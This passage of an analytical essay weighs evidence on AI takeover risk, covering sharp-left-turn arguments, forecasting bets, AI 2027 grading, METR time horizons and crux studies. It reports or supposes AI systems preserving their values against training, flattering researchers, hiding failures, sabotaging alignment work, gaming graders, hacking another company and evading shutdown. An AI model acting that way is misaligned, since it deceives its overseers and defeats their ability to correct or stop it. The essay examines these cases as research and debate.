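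That last answer leaves too much open because it states no level, so a proponent can always say that the turn is still to come. But the claim that ability carries over better than restraint can be tested on a small scale. In the Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to cheat, ordinary safety training worked in chat but failed in some longer tasks with tools. That result supports Soares's view of how training generalizes, but it is also evidence against a sudden collapse, because the failure was partial and researchers found it in time.

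Others argue that alignment carries over better than ability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate with a mostly pessimistic conclusion, suggests that the two sides partly assume different amounts of human supervision. If supervision makes the difference, a sharp left turn should be more likely in agents that work alone for weeks than in chatbots, and researchers can compare the two.

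### "Nearly no data"

Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, agrees with almost everything skeptics say about language models. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Ruthenis thought language models were basically safe and would stay safe even if companies made them a thousand times larger, because they did not secretly plan toward goals in the way people can. But in Ruthenis's view, they also could not found new fields of science without such planning. Companies want AIs that can do that, so they would eventually change the design, which would make the AIs unsafe as well as more capable. Developers might not notice the danger, because they would still think of the new system as a slightly improved language model.

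On this view, studying language models to learn about AGI is like studying gorillas to learn how to win a debate with a philosopher. A reviewer of the post thought the comparison was too strong, since existing AIs probably capture at least some of what makes human brains so capable. The reviewer still agreed that success with present systems doesn't show that alignment is easy, arguing that these systems don't yet have to pursue complicated goals in situations that developers can't simulate and where one mistake could be catastrophic.

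In the discussion after the post, Ruthenis named a result that would count against its thesis. While writing software, an AI similar to current ones would run into an unsolved mathematical problem, recognize it, and develop the new theory needed to solve it. AIs would have to make such advances routinely in most fields while remaining as harmless as the language models of 2023.

Systems built on language models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is at least close to what Ruthenis thought they could not do. They are also no longer as harmless. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects recent cases in which models considered how training would change them or tried to preserve their values, often for reasons that sounded benign.

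If the systems of 2026 are still mere language models, the post was wrong about how capable such models could become. If newer training methods have turned them into the kind of agent Ruthenis feared, their behavior is relevant data, whether good or bad. Either way, "nearly no data" is now a poor description, and a proponent who keeps using it also has to give up the Hugging Face attack as evidence.

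### One try across the gap

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that methods tested while an AI is unable to kill everyone have to work the first time once it can. People often confuse this with a prediction that there will be no warning. A passage from the book's online supplement, reproduced in the discussion of Barak's post, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. You could make your coworker Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople could still beat him up, so the trial would not show what he would do with an army.

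Carlsmith describes a similar problem in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). An AI has to behave well on "dangerous inputs", situations in which going rogue would really work, but developers want to test it on safe ones.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between AIs that are too weak to take over and AIs that could. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down, but it can't take over the world. They expect a long period in which AIs are in a similar position, able to resist people in some circumstances but not others, while people can still find and correct problems. Similarly, if people used genetic engineering to make each generation of children a little smarter, the last generation could easily defeat all unenhanced people, but parents and governments would have had many generations in which to learn.

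Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to answer the point about slow progress. If people enslaved young dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because the adults "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons would behave, whereas people have watched language models become easier to control.

Barak also expects many chances to learn. He thinks that if developers are failing to make AI safe, the failures will grow in size well before one kills everyone. He calls the before-and-after view "anti empirical" because its holders can dismiss any success as having come before the gap.

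Yudkowsky replied to him that gradual progress "does not change the need to generalize" from failures that people can learn from to one that kills them. He is right that a long series of small tests does not test the last step. But the last step is more likely to go wrong the more it differs from the earlier ones, and a long series can show whether safety methods tend to fail when conditions change. If the methods kept working through twenty large increases in what AIs could get away with, people would have some reason to expect them to work through the next. Yudkowsky and Soares would have much better evidence for their argument if the methods failed at half of those increases.

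The gap could exist however many warnings there are, so the incidents of 2026 don't refute it. They fit Barak's prediction of growing failures, but they also fit Yudkowsky's complaint that present methods make failures rarer without limiting how bad the worst one can be. Anthropic's accidental break-ins that summer also raise the practical worry that a company could cross the gap during what it believes is a test.

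Daniel Kokotajlo, who agrees that progress will be fairly continuous, told Barak he would be reassured to see AIs scheme against the company that built them, take over its data center or win its leaders' trust, and then get caught and shut down. Preferably, this would happen several times before any AI could succeed permanently. He does not expect this, because he thinks progress will be too fast.

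## Forecasts that commit to a sequence of events

Whether people get several chances to catch a scheming AI depends partly on how fast AI improves. Some forecasters have predicted a specific speed, or even dates, and people can already check some of those predictions.

The best-known forecast of speed, from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that world output will double over some period of four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before they can build the full version. An AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would already transform the economy, so fast growth should come before extremely fast growth.

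Yudkowsky, who expects economic growth to stay near 5% a year until AI kills everyone, replied in 2021 that a technology can be nearly finished and still have almost none of its eventual effect. Chimpanzees, he argued, have brains much like ours but haven't made even a tenth of our progress in space travel, and a driverless car that can handle 99% of situations is worth very little. He added that regulators slow down even the inventions that work. He granted that people will always be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one, but he doesn't expect those systems to have changed the economy much.

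Christiano's prediction could also fail if AI improves gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes most of it. Suppose AI makes up 1% of world output and everything else grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, output completes a four-year doubling about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If the AI part quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling is complete, and Christiano is wrong. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but forecasts that this growth will slow down soon.

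Past growth is little help in judging which case is more likely. Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for a doubling that was not preceded by a slower one. One candidate was the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled after failing to double in the previous 1,200 years. Even this case fits Christiano's pattern, because output had doubled over an earlier 1,200-year period.

Growth figures may also arrive too late to be useful. Kokotajlo has argued that the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe, will probably come before AI speeds up growth. Christiano's forecast is easy to refute, but the observation that refutes it could come shortly before everyone dies.

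### The search for an earlier disagreement

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky spent days looking for something they could check sooner. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky replied that they would both predict the next few years mostly by extending current trends. Their forecasts start out the same, but in Yudkowsky's, business continues as usual until the world ends abruptly, while in Christiano's, smooth growth continues until it transforms the world.

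Yudkowsky named three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the four-year doubling. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect a model that expensive until after people had dealt with the danger from AI. He offered a bet on economic growth in the comments on his February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But he admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

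They also discussed machine translation, romantic chatbots and driverless cars. Yudkowsky said his model allowed large jumps in some of these, and Christiano kept asking for numbers. If one forecaster gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance and the other gives each 5%, and none happens, the odds shift toward the second forecaster by a factor of (0.95/0.8)⁵, or about 2.4. That would have been a useful result from five small questions, but it can't be calculated if a forecaster says only that a jump would be no great surprise.

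Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky treated past surprises as evidence for his own view. One example was AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. If Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence implies nothing about ordinary progress in AI, AlphaGo can't be evidence for it. I think this is the strongest point either of them made in the exchange.

### The bet on the Math Olympiad

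They did find one question on which their probabilities differed. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high school students attempt six difficult problems, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Under the terms Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would win the bet if an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal, within the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

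Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their credit as forecasters, not money. Christiano treated their probabilities that an AI would win gold as exactly 8% (his) and 16% (Yudkowsky's), so a gold medal would double the odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster. If no AI won gold, the odds would shift toward Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Both thought a gold medal was unlikely.

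In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced models that had performed at gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad (IMO). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the IMO certified only Google's result because OpenAI had not officially entered. Traders on the website Manifold had been betting in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market that would pay out only if Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano did, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor.

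Christiano had written beforehand that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also conclude that the future was harder to predict than he had thought. But he warned that the bet provided little evidence about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer.

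He had also said that he would learn less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which he thought less than 4% likely. In 2025 both models won gold this way, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem but failed the third, which counted as the hardest that year under Christiano's rule.

Luck played a part in the result too. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. Based on difficulty ratings by a coach of the American team, only one other contest since 2000 had five problems as easy as these. With a typical set of problems, the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won.

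Yudkowsky earned some credit for giving surprises a higher probability. The bet was not about what AIs want, so someone sure that superintelligence will be harmless could have taken his side.

### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, commits to far more. It tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain's AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, and by the end of the year AI is better than people at nearly everything. In the fall, researchers find evidence that their newest AI is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds AI it can trust, and people survive.

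Events in the story happen faster than its authors thought most likely. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one author placed its speed at roughly the 80th percentile of their own expectations. Anyone who treats it as a central forecast will therefore judge it too harshly if events happen later than it describes.

AI Futures Project, the authors' organization, published its first grades in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from August, raised the pace estimate to between 70% and 90%. The table combines results from both.

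| *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of American rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| China concentrates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of this |
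| The leader can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Probably not, given what AI agents can do |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index, perhaps more |

Some of the improvement since February may come from a change in which predictions the authors graded. By August they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bug-fixing score, which had been one of their worst misses. They had reasons to prefer newer predictions, but comparing the two totals doesn't show how much AI progress had sped up. They also named public awareness of AI as their biggest error and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of it. AI does seem more prominent than it was in 2025, but forecasters who may replace a measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look right.

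The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research is also hard to interpret. The authors now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a very low score on this measure came mostly from that revision, not from slow progress since then.

Forecasters outside the group have kept their own records. FutureSearch, whose forecasters worked on the original timelines, notes that in 2025 three of the authors pushed back their dates for superhuman programming, and that in early 2026 two of them moved their dates earlier again. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* lists evidence for and against each prediction and states what would change its grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does the same for a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It grades three of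 the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as still open and two as too early to judge.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Many of these forecasts rely on a measurement by METR, the organization that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. The model's chance of completing a task that takes people a time *t* is

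1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The hours are human hours, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish in minutes.

In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's older estimate of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster trend, predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not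 slowed by November.

A small difference in the doubling time greatly changes the forecast. Going from 27 hours to a full working year of 2,000 hours takes about six doublings, which would take less than two years at the recent pace and more than three and a half at the older one. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these numbers depend on METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the recent pace that would move any milestone by only about four months.

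A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's figures for tasks AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times both figures. Part of this larger gap may come from an error the *AI 2027* team has admitted, which is that its first published graph showed horizons growing faster than its model implied.

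That same month, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged from a METR study of Anthropic that reality was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress but found no decisive evidence of this.

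Within a few months, different capable readers judged the *AI 2027* scenario somewhat too fast, wildly too fast and several months too slow. They used different measures, and the scenario didn't specify which one should count. Still, this disagreement is much healthier than the one over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because more data from inside the companies could settle it.

### Catastrophes that consist of a path

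Some researchers describe catastrophes that don't end in a sudden takeover. These forecasts are mostly about the events along the way, so they should be easier to test.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in each role, people lose a source of influence that they never had to defend. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Losses in one area can deepen losses in another, for example when companies that hardly employ anyone pay for the lobbying that shapes the law.

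Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that people could track:

- the share of national income that goes to AI, counted separately from other capital
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision
- how much of the culture people consume comes from AI
- how far lawmaking depends on AI, and whether people can still understand the laws

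Few of these have an agreed measurement yet. The closest familiar statistic is labor's share of income, which has reached a record low in American business. That fits the theory, but the share also fell by several points between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before AI chatbots were widely used. Economists who expect automation to make everyone richer also predict a further fall.

A better test would be whether voters can still limit AI when they want to. If gradual disempowerment is under way, even a clear majority of voters should find it harder to limit AI in an industry as AI takes over more of the work there. If they keep succeeding in the most automated industries, that would be strong evidence against the theory, however low labor's share of income falls.

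The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A *decisive* risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk builds up as smaller harms weaken society, until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. People can observe all of these, but Kasirzadeh gives no critical level for any of them, so nobody can say how close a country is to collapse.

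The speed of recovery might be a more useful sign than the number of harms. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 10 in each shock, and regains 3 a year. If a shock comes every five years, the society recovers fully each time. If one comes every two years, it loses a net 4 points per cycle and has nothing left after about half a century. Someone who measured only the size of the shocks couldn't tell the two cases apart, but measuring resilience before each shock would reveal the decline within a decade.

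### How well forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of forecasting. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts on questions that could by then be answered. Three of the AI questions concerned scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and another concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad.

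| Outcome by mid-2025 | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge score (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Reading score (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one result than to four.

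The more worried group was therefore less mistaken about AI. But across all the questions that had been resolved, the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records on near-term questions gave no reason to prefer either side's view of extinction.

Forecasters don't always err in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey from the start of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a score of 88% on the bug-fixing test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they expected only about half the revenue that the leading companies earned. Experts and superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's long-term impact, according to a spring 2026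 survey reported in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

### If the dates come true and the ending does not

Suppose that AI automates programming in 2027, as *AI 2027* predicts, and that superintelligence follows within a year, but that in 2035 the AIs are still doing what people ask. Graders would have marked one prediction after another as correct, and anyone who took these successes as evidence of the fatal ending would have become increasingly confident of something false.

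*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one in which humanity survives, and they share every event up to the fall of 2027. If all those events happened as described, they would be equally probable under either ending. The likelihood ratio between the endings would therefore be 1, meaning the match would not be evidence for one over the other.

If a forecast's milestones arrive on schedule, people should still become more worried about the near future. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030, and a 30% chance that it kills everyone if it does. That makes a 12% chance of extinction from superintelligence built by 2030. If the milestones arrive on schedule and this person raises the 40% to 80%, the risk doubles to 24%, even though their view of what a superintelligence would want hasn't changed. A government would have good reason to act on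 the higher figure. A skeptic who gave only a 0.1% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if it arrived would have much less reason to act, and the milestones don't show that the skeptic is wrong.

Getting dates right is a reason to trust a forecaster's predictions about an AI's goals only if the same reasoning produced both. The dates in *AI 2027* come mostly from trends in computing power and in the length of tasks AI can complete, while the fatal ending comes from a story about training, in which an AI learns to value success at its work more than honesty, then hides this from its developers.

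*AI 2027* does include predictions about AIs' goals before its fatal ending. In its late-2025 chapter, the leading AI flatters researchers and sometimes hides evidence that it failed at a task, but real users see nothing as extreme as the incidents of 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project names Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample to that last prediction. By September 2027, the newest AI is secretly undermining alignment research and planning to make its successor loyal to itself, and its developers catch it partly by examining its internal workings. Graders could score these predictions separately from the ones about ability. If companies build AI that does most of their research, and find no sabotage when they examine its internal workings with tools shown to detect planted sabotage, *AI 2027* could have failed the test that bears most directly on its fatal ending,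 even if all its dates were right.

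## Which observations should change whose mind

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides of the dispute to name events that could happen by 2030 and to say how much each event would change their estimate of the danger from AI.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants to argue online for eight weeks. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned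 participant 31.

The concerned and skeptical groups both forecast the probability that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments accounted for little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring.

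Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because at the end each group could list the other's main arguments fairly well. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain it either, because when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

### Two measures of a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. For each candidate crux, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and how they would rate the danger if it happened. Their rating if it did not happen can be calculated from these answers, because the two possible ratings, weighted by probability, have to average to the present one.

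Suppose someone puts the risk at 3%, gives a crux a 15% chance of coming true, and would move to 10% if it did. If *q* is their estimate when it does not come true, then

0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × *q* = 3%,

so *q* is about 1.8%. This person will probably become slightly less worried and has a small chance of becoming much more worried.

The *value of information* measures how much one person can expect to learn from a crux. If the crux has probability *c* and moves the person from *p* to *p*₁ when it comes true and to *p*₀ when it doesn't, its value is

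*c* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*),

where *D*(*x*, *p*) = *x* log(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and it is zero if the person's estimate does not move. Rosenberg and colleagues also divide the result by the value of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux in the example is worth about 8% of the oracle. If the person gave it only a 1% chance of coming true, the same jump to 10% would be worth about 0.4%, because they would hardly expect to make it.

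The *value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people can expect their estimates to be once they know the answer to a question. One pair in the study, under the aliases Blake and Yael, put the risk at 0.2% and 22.9% respectively. Their crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can plan how to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Blake gave this a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these two estimates using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%.

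If the answer is yes, Yael moves to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so the gap widens from about 23 points to 30. If the answer is no, Yael moves to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19 points. With a 22% chance of yes, the average gap is about 21.7 points, one point narrower than at the start. On the study's logarithmic scale, the crux removes about 5% of the disagreement.

Blake and Yael were the median pair on this crux, which would narrow the disagreement between the two sides more than any other in the study. It would do so mainly if evaluators find nothing, because the concerned side would then become a little less worried.

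### What would move each side

The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the questions. Before considering any of these events, the two groups put the risk at about 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
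| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Evaluators find copying, resource gathering and shutdown avoidance | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
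| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Each group expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such a change as a sign of persuasive new evidence. The concerned group would also learn something if superforecasters became worried, but the median skeptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers became less worried.

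The other differences follow from what each group was unsure about. Skeptics doubted that AI would seek power and thought killing everyone would be very hard, so they wanted to see dangerous behavior or a technology that could kill everyone. The concerned group already expected dangerous behavior but was less sure whether anyone would solve alignment in time, so a theoretical solution would have reassured them enormously. It would not have moved the median skeptic, who put little weight on theoretical arguments in either direction.

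The median concerned participant would stay at 25% if the answer to the crux about evaluators were yes. Some thought such a finding would mean dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would show that evaluators were catching problems early.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate after several years of 4% economic growth, or after four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said the answer would depend entirely on who judged them. Experiments on power-seeking are therefore more likely to persuade people if they rule out role-play and confused instructions as explanations.

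The groups were closer when asked about the next thousand years. The concerned gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450, and we can learn little about 2450 from what happens before 2030.

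One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said that if an argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it is weak. The skeptics also had less at stake in being right than people who have devoted their careers to AI safety. This has some force, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within two years, and they have underestimated AI's progress. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with past trends needs a longer argument than someone who expects them to continue, so the length of the argument is not a sign of bias.

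People can also predict only roughly what will change their minds. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, their median was 17%, below their starting estimate. They also rarely expected new policies to change their estimates much, but new attention from policymakers changed three participants' estimates a lot during the study.

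A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Its modest result is typical of adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports what 29 scholars said about 13 such projects in other fields. The scholars rarely abandoned their theories but often came away with a better idea of when each side's theory holds. Even these findings may be too favorable, because nobody who had given up on a project replied.

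### Cruxes that may have resolved early

One of the questions for 2030 was whether an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. In November 2026, the community behind the proof checker Lean certified a proof of it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. Under the question's terms, a panel decides whether the AI produced the key pieces, but the answer looks like yes.

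Skeptics had given this outcome a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%, so it counts slightly in favor of the skeptics as forecasters. It should hardly affect anyone's view of the danger. The skeptics' median estimate of the danger, assuming this outcome, was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%, slightly lower than its original estimate.

Another question was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and ten of the best bots on Metaculus.

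The skeptics also thought it would be informative to see whether developers would disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking. OpenAI's agents did hack in July 2026. Whether this led the developer to disable the system may now depend on whether stopping an agent counts, and that question of definition is a poor basis for anyone's view of extinction.

The leading crux still appears to be unresolved. It requires evaluators to find all three abilities, either in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. METR did not think models from early 2026 could hide evidence of going rogue on a larger scale, and even hiding it would fall short of evading shutdown. The July agents broke into another company's systems, but METR's findings about the attack do not establish that they could keep copies of themselves running while people tried to stop them.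 If evaluators find all three abilities by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate should rise tenfold, to 1%, which would still leave the two sides very far apart.

### Other attempts to locate the disagreement

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the same dispute through what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, without bringing anyone together. They used three AI models to break down the guests' statements into conclusions and supporting claims, then to compare optimists with pessimists and look for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

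On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about current facts, and 11% were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AIs could contain the damage from a serious failure. Optimists tended to describe AI as something people design, and pessimists as something whose abilities and goals emerge in ways its makers can't foresee.

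This is partly encouraging, because experiments can help settle questions about causes but not about values. But many of the causal claims are about AIs that nobody has built yet. The method also has no category for disagreement over how far to trust a long theoretical argument, which Rosenberg and colleagues found was a major difference between their groups.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform society. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Kokotajlo and others who co-wrote the rival scenario. Both sides agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably soon be too easy for AI, that alignment is unsolved, and that a far more general AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. A new benchmark record is therefore weak evidence for either view over the other. The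 speed at which companies hand over important decisions to AI, once it can make them, would be better evidence.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose replacing the probability of extinction with quantities that researchers can measure. They suggest three:

- the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behavior in time
- the chance that they stop it once they have detected it in time
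- the chance that society preserves or restores essential functions after a specified disruption

If people detect 95% of dangerous behaviors in time and stop 90% of those, they contain about 86% of them. A single figure like this is weak evidence about extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery from a local incident doesn't show that civilization could recover from a global one. The trend as AI becomes more capable would be more useful. Skeptics who trust in trial and error should expect the share of dangerous behaviors that people contain to hold steady or rise, while proponents should expect it to fall. Researchers would have to plant some of the dangerous behavior, because otherwise their count would leave out every case that nobody noticed.

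### Two changes of view in 2026

According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In 2022 he had given a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. The main evidence he named is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This evidence is relevant to what AI will pursue as well as to when it will be powerful. Nobody can calculate how much it changed his mind, because he described the risk as "high" without giving a number.

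Christiano is also one of the five researchers in the first row of the table of cruxes. The median concerned participant said in effect that the risk would be about 32% if fewer than three of the five halved their estimates by 2030.

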